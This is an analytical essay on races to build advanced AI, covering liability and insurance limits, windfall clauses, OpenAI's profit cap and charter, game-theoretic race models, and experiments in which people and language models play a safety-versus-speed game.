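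Liability law could in principle close the gap by making the developer pay for all the harm it does, but a developer cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company has $500 billion to lose, and a possible disaster would do $10 trillion of damage. Tests costing $1 billion would cut the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. They would save the world $10 billion in expected harm but save the company only $500 million, so it would skip them. Askell and colleagues make the more general point that companies may underweight the worst outcomes if their ability to pay caps the cost.

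Insurance raises the cap, but not by nearly enough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, which would pay for 2,000 deaths at $10 million each. Existing policies also exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

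Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, estimated from mid-2025 finances that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could absorb a $20 billion judgment, while most AI start-ups would go bankrupt. He was unsure about OpenAI and thought Anthropic might be able to raise the money. The start-ups have grown a great deal since, but even a company that could somehow turn a trillion dollars of market value into cash after causing a disaster could pay for only 100,000 deaths.

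Nobody could sue or collect damages if everyone were dead, so Tan proposes that developers hand over capital before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In his model, the penalty has to be twice the cost of global ruin (2*D*, or 200 in the numerical example) to raise the players' deployment threshold to the joint threshold. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much, but a smaller penalty still helps. A penalty of 50 would raise the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 25.

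But his formula seems to overstate the sum. It applies the penalty only if the system is unsafe, while under his proposal an uncertified developer forfeits the money either way. If forfeiture is certain, the deposit only has to equal the expected loss, which is 40 in the example. Even this smaller deposit is far more than any real company could pay if *D* is the cost of global ruin. The scheme also requires someone who can certify that a system is safe.

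Markets give developers some incentive to be safe, because customers avoid products they know to be dangerous and a bad accident ruins a reputation. But Askell and colleagues point out that customers can't easily judge the safety of a complex AI system, and that learning from failures works poorly if the first one is irreversible. People who never bought the product, including those not yet born, can't pressure the developer by refusing to buy it. Financial markets have a related weakness in Pinter's model. Investors demand compensation for their exposure to a common disaster, but each treats its probability as given, so nobody pays for making it more likely.

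Drug companies also race to market, but Askell and colleagues think they seldom race to the bottom on safety, because regulation, liability and market pressure make them bear more of the cost of failure. AI is harder to regulate well because regulators may not be able to measure the risk, companies can move abroad, and a system can do damage faster than officials can respond.

Some obvious rules may also fail. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are few competitors, extra resources make each one's system safer, so limiting companies' computing power in that case can make their systems less safe. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties or limit on speed. Gan accepts that the audits could reduce risk, but in his model the accord does not slow the race, because each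 laboratory gains as much as before from going faster.

Experts expect considerable risk to remain even after sensible precautions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts about a future in which companies and governments had adopted cost-effective safeguards. They still put the probability of catastrophe above 5 percent for each of 24 AI risks, and above 10 percent for five of them. The study acknowledges that biases may have inflated these judgments, but a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks.

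## How the answer changes when the benefits are shared

So far a safe win has been worth 100 to the world whichever developer gets it, which assumes that much of the benefit reaches people outside the winning company. If more of it reaches them, *A* and *B* go up, because the same money can help people who have less much more than it helps a rich shareholder. Sharing can also narrow the gap between *a* and *b*, because the winner gives up part of its prize and the loser may get something.

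The safety cut in the running example, which adds five points to the chance of winning and takes four points off safety, changes the developer's expected value by 1.8 − 0.04 · *b*. The developer gains slightly from the cut at *b* = 40, breaks even at 45, and loses above 45. A much smaller cut would still benefit the developer until *b* reached 50. If the winner has to pay the loser directly, the effect is stronger, because *a* falls as *b* rises, and a payment of 3.5 points is enough to make the developer lose by cutting.

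Gifts to the public are less certain to change the developer's behaviour, because they raise *b* only to the extent that the developer cares about the recipients or that its own staff and owners are among them.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety, and sharing the benefits broadly can improve two of them. One is "shared upside", meaning large gains for everyone if all cooperate. The other is "low advantage", meaning a company gains little by cheating while the others cooperate.

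### When the winner keeps the gains

Now suppose the winner keeps nearly everything and a safe win is worth only 50 to the world. Waiting is worth 70, so the world is better off if nobody builds the system, even if it is certain to be safe. A developer without a rival would build it anyway, because building is still worth 80 to it.

More safety research can't resolve that disagreement. If a safe win is worth 100 to the world, building the system is better than waiting only if its chance of being safe is above 0.7. If a safe win is worth 80, the chance must be above 0.875, and if it is worth less than 70, waiting is better even if the system is certain to be safe. A safe system could be worth less than no system if it took away things people have now, such as their wages or their say in how they are governed.

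If somebody is going to build the system regardless, the world has to compare the possible winners. Suppose the developer would share its gains (*A* = 100) and the rival would not (*B* = 50). If the rival's system has a 0.8 chance of being safe, the world should prefer the developer to win as long as the developer's system has more than a 0.4 chance. The world should also accept a small cut in safety to help the developer win, but one slightly smaller than the usual cut, which would lower the world's expected value from 60 to 59.8. Developers can abuse this reasoning, since any of them can promise to share its gains.

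### Safe for its maker, dangerous for others

The owner of a safe system may also use it to spy on opponents or evade the law. Askell and colleagues discuss facial recognition, which Microsoft itself warned could help people violate privacy or suppress political speech. The technology can cause these harms while working correctly, for example by identifying every protester in a crowd.

If the winner would use a safe system to dominate everyone else, that win might be worth only 10 to the world, and testing would then add little. Raising the chance of safety from 0.8 to 1 would add 2 points, compared with 20 when a safe win is worth 100. Someone who considers permanent domination worse than the disaster would put *A* below 0, and on that view every improvement in safety would make the world's prospects worse.

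Whether or not a winner could in fact dominate others, OpenAI has treated the danger as real since at least 2018, when it promised in its Charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) prefers a future in which power is decentralised among people to one in which a few companies control superintelligence.

In November 2026 OpenAI argued that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". That is a reason to want several developers, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that adding ordinary competitors makes the race more dangerous. Sharing the benefits of winning might let the world have several developers without giving each of them so much reason to hurry.

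### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away a large share of its profits if they ever become extremely large. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes their main aim as fairness and analyzes how such a promise would affect safety. Any one company is unlikely to make profits that large, so signing costs it little in expected revenue.

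The paper adds the clause to the 2013 race model, in which each firm has some level of capability and gives up speed for safety. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a loser, where *e* is enmity. Under the clause, the winner gives a share *p* of the prize to good causes. Firms discount donated money by a proportion *d*, called their "donation enmity". A firm with *d* = 0 values donated money as much as money it keeps, while a firm with *d* = 1 considers a donation no better than a disaster.

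A safe win is then worth 1 − *p* · *d* to the winner and (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) + *p*(1 − *d*) to a loser, so enmity falls to

*e* · (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* · *d*)

Suppose both developers in the running example pledge to donate half the prize and value donations at 80 percent of money kept, so that *d* = 0.2. The winner keeps 50 points and values the donation at 40, for a total of 90. The loser gets 20 from what the winner keeps and the same 40 from the donation, for a total of 60. Enmity drops from 0.6 to 0.33, and the usual safety cut would lower the developer's expected value from 60 to 59.2.

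A pledge of just over a tenth would be enough to stop that cut if both developers signed. If the developer signed alone, it would have to pledge about 56 percent, because the rival's win would still be worth only 40 to it. Pledging alone makes the developer's own win better for the world, but does much less to slow the developer down than a joint pledge would.

In the paper's main version, firms know each other's capabilities. If the leader is too careful, its rival will prefer to cut safety and overtake it. The highest safety level the leader can choose without this happening is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 0.5, the leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.5. The half pledge with *d* = 0.2 would reduce enmity to 0.28 and raise the leader's safety level to about 0.9.

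### When firms would sign

A firm might prefer to keep its own gains while its rivals pledge to give theirs away. The paper's solution is an assurance contract, under which no pledge takes effect until every competitor has signed. Each firm then only has to decide whether it is better off if everyone signs than if nobody does.

The paper's standard case has two firms with an enmity of 0.5. Each firm's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and the firms decide whether to sign before they learn who is ahead. Without a clause, the equations give a 23 percent chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.58 for each firm. If both pledge the entire prize, enmity falls to 0, both choose full safety, and each gets 1 − *d* whoever wins. Signing therefore raises each firm's expected payoff if *d* is below about 0.42, which the paper reports as 0.4.

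Firms are willing to sign partly for reasons unrelated to safety. Even if the race were completely safe, they would sign with a donation enmity (*d*) of up to 0.25, because the pledge evens out what a winner and a loser get. Between 0.25 and 0.42, they sign only because the pledge also removes the risk of disaster.

Firms find the clause more attractive when the race is more dangerous. By the same equations, adding a third firm raises the chance of disaster to 32 percent and the highest acceptable *d* to 0.54. That is above the enmity of 0.5, so firms would sign even if they would rather see a rival keep the prize than see it go to charity. Greater enmity and more closely matched capabilities also raise the limit. The paper advises policymakers not to make the race more dangerous to get firms to sign, since the negotiations might fail and leave everyone in more danger.

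Firms can also sign a clause after they know who is ahead. The leader then does best with the smallest pledge that makes it choose full safety. If its safety would otherwise be 0.5 and the donation enmity *d* is 0.2, it pledges about 56 percent of the prize and its payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.89. If the leader's safety without a clause would be *s*, a suitable pledge exists as long as *d* is at most 1/(1 + *s*). A *d* of one half is always low enough, unless the leader would have been completely safe anyway.

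### Would the pledge hold?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* concludes that firms would have no reason to abandon an early pledge after learning their position in the race. This seems wrong for many leaders. Under the paper's equations, the leader in the standard case is far enough ahead to choose full safety without any clause in 56 percent of races, and such a leader only loses by giving money away. If both firms have pledged everything and *d* is 0.4, the leader would do better without the clause in about 72 percent of races. Under an assurance contract, if the leader left, the other firm would be released too. The pledge therefore has to become binding before anyone knows who is ahead, and stay binding afterwards.

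That may be hard to arrange. The paper repeats a warning from O'Keefe and colleagues that a company with windfall profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it, so a court order is least useful against the companies people most want to restrain. Every serious competitor also has to sign, and the paper leaves how to do this across borders to future research. A company could also reinvest its earnings for years, becoming more powerful without reporting enough profit to trigger the clause.

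Money is also only part of what a winner gets. The model assumes that the winner can share the prize, which is true of money but much less so of prestige or political influence. Suppose a developer dislikes its rival's values and rates the rival's safe win at 10, which is 90 points below its own. Of that gap, 30 points are money and 60 are power. Compensating the developer for the whole financial loss would raise *b* to 40, and the usual safety cut would still be in its interest.

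Askell and colleagues are more optimistic about motives other than profit, such as the wish to help people, which they think will rarely conflict with responsible development. Altman's experience seems to have been different. In a blog post quoted by Desmarais (2026) in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, he compares AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". He proposes to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. This addresses the desire for control more directly than a donation does, although people can have access to a product without having a say in how its maker runs it.

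A pledge might also discourage companies from building something valuable. The model can't show this, because its firms are already in the race and the prize is fixed. In the running example, the system has a 0.8 chance of being safe and waiting is worth 70, so a developer with no rival builds only if its own safe win is worth more than 87.5. With *d* at 0.2, a pledge of more than 62.5 percent would make it wait. The world would then lose 10 points if a safe win is worth 100 to everyone, but gain 30 if the win is worth only 50. The pledge that raises the win from 50 to 100 may itself be large enough to stop the project, so the world can demand only so much generosity from a company that is free to walk away.

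### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI tried something close to a one-company windfall clause. It began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, Microsoft initially invested $1 billion and could receive at most 100 times that amount. The nonprofit had the right to all profits above the investors' caps.

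OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns long before any windfall arrived. In late 2024 investors provided another $6.6 billion, which Mint reports would become debt unless OpenAI adopted a structure without caps. OpenAI did so in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all stockholders now share proportionally in any increase in the company's value.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant entitling it to an undisclosed number of extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. These terms appear in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan.

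The new arrangement is better for the Foundation if OpenAI does moderately well and probably much worse if it does extremely well. Under the old terms, the Foundation's ordinary stake was only about 2 percent, and the rest of its entitlement would have been worthless unless profits reached the caps. But if the company had $10 trillion to distribute and the caps came to $1 trillion, the old terms would have given the nonprofit at least $9 trillion. Its new 26 percent stake would give it $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant adds. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* calls the change an enormous loss for this reason.

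How much the public benefits also depends on how fast the Foundation spends. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* announced that the Foundation would initially focus on a $25 billion commitment, but gave no timetable. The Foundation then pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). That is about half of one percent of its stake in OpenAI, which Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated to be worth close to $200 billion as of September 2026.

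A large shareholding also gives the Foundation some reason to want OpenAI's rivals to lose, because it gains when OpenAI wins but gets nothing from its shares if a rival does. A clause signed by every developer could pay the same charity whoever won. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed, and that this could bias the Foundation's safety committee, which can halt the release of a model.

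As a legal counterweight, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. In the notation used here, they must decide those questions with *A* and *B* instead of *a* and *b*. The safety committee's chair testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and every director of the nonprofit except the committee's chair also sits on the company's board.

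### The promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's Charter makes the more radical promise that OpenAI will stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It also counts OpenAI's mission as fulfilled if the company's work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI. A company that fully believed this would have almost no enmity towards a value-aligned, safety-conscious rival.

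A company that does have enmity can lose by keeping its promise to assist a rival. Suppose the developer in the running example has fallen behind and has a 20 percent chance of winning. Staying in the race is worth 41.6 to it. If it helps the rival instead, and this raises the rival's chance of building a safe system from 0.8 to 0.9, the developer gets only 36, although the world's expected value rises from 80 to 90. The developer would willingly keep its promise only if the rival's safe win were worth more than about 61.5 to it, so the promise is much easier to believe if the rival has also agreed to share its gains.

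The wording leaves OpenAI plenty of room to decline. It does not specify who decides whether a rival is value-aligned or how close the rival must be, and a company that wants to keep racing can always doubt its rival's values.

The promise still formally stands. Delaware News (2025) reported that Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring on the condition that the company use the Charter's principles, and California's memorandum has a similar provision. However, the commitment is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain thinks it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

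Altman's principles of April 2026 do not mention stepping aside. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. Desmarais concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but omitting the promise from the new principles does not withdraw it from the Charter. Not For Private Gain found that the Charter was still posted in September with the clause intact, though OpenAI had given little indication of how it regarded the obligation.

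The question may soon matter in practice. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, and the leading American developers are only months apart, a rival could also have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. But OpenAI could argue that the promise applies only to a project that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does.

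## How separate choices add up to a race

In the running example, the developer gained 0.2 points by lowering its safety from 0.80 to 0.76 for a better chance of winning. The rival's values mirror the developer's, so it can gain in the same way. If both lower their safety to 0.76, each again has an even chance of winning, but both systems are less safe. Each developer's expected value falls from 56 to 53.2, and the world's falls from 80 to 76.

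Neither developer can fix this alone. If one goes back to 0.80 while the other stays at 0.76, it wins only 45 percent of the time and its expected value drops further, to 52.7.

Each developer can still gain by cutting safety a little more. If safety keeps trading for speed at the same rate and the developers move in very small steps, then under the marginal rule they keep gaining from cuts until both safety levels have fallen to about 0.67. The expected value is then 46.7 points for each developer and 66.7 for the world. Waiting is worth 70 to the world, so the race ends up worse for the world than waiting, even though it was better at the developers' starting safety levels.

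### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out where this downward movement stops for any number of competing teams. A journal published the model in 2016, and several later papers respond to it.

In this section, *n* is the number of teams, not the value of waiting. Each team has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

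The size of *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is 10, a weak team can rarely overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions, because that adds at most 1 to its score. If *μ* is close to 0, the teams' levels of precaution almost entirely decide who wins, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think *μ* depends mostly on the technology, so the best way to influence it may be to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks gains little.

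In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This seemed a fair description of AI research in 2013. People knew what resources they had, but not how hard the problem was or which route would lead to a solution.

The teams are then in identical positions, so they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Each extra win replaces a rival's win, and the difference between the two is worth *s* · *e* to the team, so it gains *ε* · *s* · *e*/*μ*. But in the share 1/*n* of races that it would have won anyway, its system is now less safe by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. When the gain equals the cost, no team has a reason to move, and

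*s* = *μ*/(*e* · *n*)

If *μ* is at least *e* · *n*, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

The running example fits this formula. Giving up four points of safety raises a developer's chance of winning by five points, which corresponds to *μ* = 0.8. With two developers and enmity of 0.6, the formula gives a safety level of 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, which is where the developers stopped. Adding a third developer would lower safety to 0.44. With only two, halving enmity to 0.3 would be enough for complete safety.

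Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims, all of which could lower enmity. Merging teams into joint projects would also leave fewer competitors.

### Why knowing more can add risk

Suppose next that each team knows only its own capability. In equilibrium, a team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/(*e* · *n* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams cut safety the most. They seldom win, so an unsafe system does them little harm in expectation, and cutting safety may win them a race they would otherwise lose.

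If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, with a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. Suppose the leader's safety is *s*, its lead is *Δ* and enmity is *e*. The second team can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *Δ* instead of the (1 − *e*) · *s* it expects from losing. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* is above *Δ*/*e*, so the leader sets its safety no higher than *Δ*/*e*. The windfall clause model uses the same rule.

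The table applies the three sets of formulas to a race with *μ* = 1.5 and gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In every row, the outcome is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. With two teams and an enmity of 1, both teams then choose a safety level of 0.75. If each team learns its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A team at the top of the range, with a capability of 1.5, still chooses 0.75, but any less capable team chooses less.

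Public knowledge of capabilities is harmful when two teams turn out to be close. With enmity of 0.5, two teams without this knowledge both choose complete safety. With it, the leader can be completely safe and still stay ahead only if its lead is at least 0.5, which happens in 44 percent of races. In the other 56 percent, it has to give up some safety to stay ahead. Races with a large lead don't make up for this, because the teams would have been completely safe then anyway.

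In this model, a race is most dangerous when the teams are close and know it. Amodei describes a similar situation when he remarks that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that outsiders can do much to change what teams know, and they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The one exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 6, going from two teams to five then lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams cut corners and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

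### If a small lead does not settle the race

All this assumes that the team with the highest score wins, however small the margin. A commenter on *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* argued that the surprising result about information comes from that assumption. Ignorance helps because a team that can't see its rivals' scores doesn't know whether a tiny cut in safety will be enough to win. If the winner is uncertain for other reasons, as the commenter expects, ignorance makes less difference, and a little more information is probably harmless.

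The running example supports the objection. Its two developers know that they are level, which in Armstrong and colleagues' public race would mean a safety level of 0 and certain disaster. But they stop at a safety level of 0.67, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning only slightly.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, studies the point in a two-player model. It adds a parameter for decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. The 2013 model is the extreme case, with infinite decisiveness. For most values of the other parameters, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, and it is often safer in moderately decisive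 races.

Players who learn each other's capability cut corners if they are close and take fewer risks if they are far apart. As luck becomes more important, cutting safety improves a player's chance of winning by less, so informed players become more careful unless they are nearly level. Players who know only their own capability can't rule out a close race, so they keep taking risks. Luck also adds danger, because weak players take the most risks and luck lets them win more often.

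Emery and colleagues illustrate the danger of ignorance with the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller and other physicists feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The project went ahead partly because the US government did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Better information might have eased the pressure, although the draft also cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks once Germany was clearly losing.

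The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, and models overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's safety and the losers'. Giving the losers more weight makes the race more dangerous, because losers tend to be weak teams that have cut corners and because each player can rely on the others' precautions instead of its own.

If the two developers in the running example have equal weight, one developer's cut in safety from 0.80 to 0.76 lowers overall safety only to 0.78. The cut raises that developer's expected value from 56 to 56.9, compared with 56.2 when only the winner's safety matters. In the race with no finish line, the same cut reduced the developer's expected value, because either system could ruin everything by itself. In a weighted average, the rival's precautions partly make up for the cut. The weighted average is the better description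 only if a careful developer's system can protect the world from a careless developer's. Otherwise, it makes cutting corners look too attractive.

### Leaders and laggards

In both of these models, each team chooses its safety level once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), also a preliminary draft, models two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version its knowledge allows or a weaker version it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up.

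A close race can be more or less dangerous than an uneven one, depending on how hostile the states are and how far behind the laggard is. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too far behind to win even by cutting corners, the laggard holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up. If the states are bitter enemies and the laggard is close behind, it gambles on a risky system, and the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this with runners near the end of a race. Those who are level have little reason to risk cheating and those far behind give up, but someone slightly behind may see a short cut as the only chance of winning. The leading state may respond to the laggard's gamble by taking more risks itself, since deploying first also prevents the laggard from doing something reckless.

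In this model a larger lead can increase the danger, whereas in the 2013 model with public information it always reduces it. A policy that holds back the second-placed state could therefore make things better or worse. It would probably help if that state is friendly, but it might turn a capable enemy into the desperate laggard that makes the race more dangerous in this model.

Safety research can also backfire in this model, because a safer technology is more tempting to deploy. This can happen even without a race. If a lone developer values a safe win at 100 and waiting at 70, it will wait when its system has a 69 percent chance of being safe. If research raises that chance to 71 percent, the developer will build the system, and the chance of disaster goes from zero to 29 percent. Further research can then only lower the risk. Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements reliably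 reduce the total risk only once a technology is safe enough, and that this threshold is lower when enmity is high.

### When the most reckless developer sets the standard

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which a cautious developer doesn't make the race safer. Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. If any player goes past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe, so the chance of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. If there is no catastrophe, players with looser restrictions have a better chance of winning the prize.

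Suppose a reckless developer has already loosened its restrictions enough to create a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. A more careful developer can loosen its own to the same point and improve its chance of winning without raising that risk, so it does. In every equilibrium where developers don't choose at random, they all end up with the same restrictions, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others do. The developer that values winning most determines which levels of restriction can last, because it has the strongest reason to loosen further.

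This result holds only if the developers' risks coincide exactly. They all face the same threshold, so if one system at a given level is harmless, a second one at that level is too. If each system could fail in its own way, a careful developer that copied a reckless one would add a new danger, and might prefer to hold back.

Polborn's model also has a parameter for how strongly looser restrictions improve the chance of winning, which works much like decisiveness. If it is high enough, every player drops all restrictions, even if each cares far more about avoiding the catastrophe than about winning. Extreme recklessness is always a possible equilibrium, because a player that tightened its restrictions alone would reduce its chance of winning without making anyone safer. If a better equilibrium exists, players may be able to settle on it.

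A single developer would be careful, and the danger may be greatest with just two. This is because with more players, a small loosening of safety precautions is less likely to decide who wins. By Polborn's formula, two is the most dangerous number whenever the most eager player would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe. However, Armstrong and colleagues generally found that danger grows with every added team, and so did Polborn's later work with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. There is no general answer to whether a race among five laboratories is more dangerous than a race between two.

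### A race of many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models AI development as a series of rounds. Developers earn some income in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. In each round, a developer can work safely, at some cost, or skip the precautions and move *q* times as fast. A developer that always skips precautions has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings, and half that probability if it skips them half the time.

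The developers in this model tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than calculate an equilibrium, and the researchers work out which behaviour becomes common. Some developers are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others start safely and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

When the finish is near and the prize outweighs the income from individual rounds, two thresholds divide the results. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they get it *q* times sooner, so each earns *q* times as much per round if it avoids a setback. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe only if (1 − *p*) · *q* is below 1, or

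*p* > 1 − 1/*q*

Being better for the group isn't enough to make safe behaviour spread. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the unsafe one takes the whole prize. Leaving speed and setbacks aside, an unsafe developer that meets each kind of opponent equally often wins three times as much as a safe one. It gets half a prize against its own kind and a whole one against a safe opponent, while a safe developer gets half a prize and nothing. Safe behaviour wins out only if

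*p* > 1 − 1/(3*q*)

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety without any regulation. Between the thresholds, they would all be better off choosing safety, but they become unsafe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and think regulation is useful there. The zone grows with more than two developers because a larger group is more likely to include someone unsafe who takes the prize.

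Han and colleagues call the range below 33 percent the innovation zone, where taking risks raises social welfare and rules that prevent it do harm. With a 20 percent chance of a setback, unsafe developers earn 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2 times as much per round as safe ones. But "social welfare" here means the developers' average payoff, which reflects their joint interest and may be very different from the world's interest. The only benefit is getting the prize sooner. Han and colleagues report similar zones when the racers share the setback, but even then nobody outside the race loses anything. Their conclusion fits a product that might fail commercially much better than a system that might cause an irreversible disaster.

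If the finish is far away, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and safe behaviour is usually common. Developers may then be more cautious than is best for them as a group, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging some risk-taking. In such a race, how often unsafe work is discovered matters more than how much faster it is. Policymakers would therefore need to know roughly how close the finish is before choosing a rule, but people disagree about that as much as they do about the risk.

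### Testing the race on people

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han has the same payoffs per round as one version of this model. In each round, two safe players earn 1 point each and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If one player is safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end receives 100 points, and tied players split them. A winner who suffers a setback loses everything earned in the game.

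Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 before setbacks. Setbacks reduce that 68 to 61.2 if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27.2 if it is 60 percent, and 6.8 if it is 90 percent. So at the two higher risk levels, both players would do far better if both were safe.

But a single unsafe choice is enough to beat an opponent who is always safe, because it puts the player half a step ahead. It adds little risk, since the risk depends on the share of choices that are unsafe. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that one choice raises the player's expected total from 59 to about 97. The game therefore has the same sharp cutoff as the 2013 model, which may be one reason why players took no more care when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent.

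The main analysis covers 338 people, whom the researchers recruited online. Questions about risky gambles before the game did not predict who would choose unsafe development. People who began with an unsafe choice were somewhat more likely to make others later. After seeing the first results, the researchers added the version with a 10 percent maximum. Players in it seem to have chosen unsafe development more often than the others. (A caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the statistics and the discussion agree.)

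The effect of the opponent's last move is strong in the main analysis. It is weaker, and narrowly misses statistical significance, in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more prone to unsafe play than others. Part of what looks like retaliation may be a pair's general tendency toward unsafe play.

The finding about falling behind is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies only to pairs in which both players had just made a safe choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those ahead were estimated to be more likely than those behind to make another.

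Fernández Domingos and Han fitted the results with a model in which players copy successful strategies, as in the 2019 paper. When copying is strong, the model predicts almost entirely unsafe play at a 60 percent maximum and almost entirely safe play at 90 percent, but people showed no such jump. In the version that fits best, behaviour is so random and copying so weak that success hardly affects which strategies spread, so it is poor evidence that competition selects for unsafe strategies.

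### The same game with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to seven large language models. They also reanalysed the human data and reproduced the main published estimates almost exactly. People had chosen unsafe development in 56 percent of the first five rounds, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

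Players with similar averages can behave differently. The researchers sorted players' moves into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, but Claude Opus 5 used only two. It chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when the risk was high. Given the totals above, if both players make the same choice throughout, Opus 5's choice is the better one at each of these risk levels. The researchers do not treat such patterns as evidence that a model understood the game or would be safe elsewhere.

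They have good reason. A small model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven, recalled the game's rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Telling a model to be risk-seeking instead of risk-averse also raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitude to risk had almost no connection with how they played.

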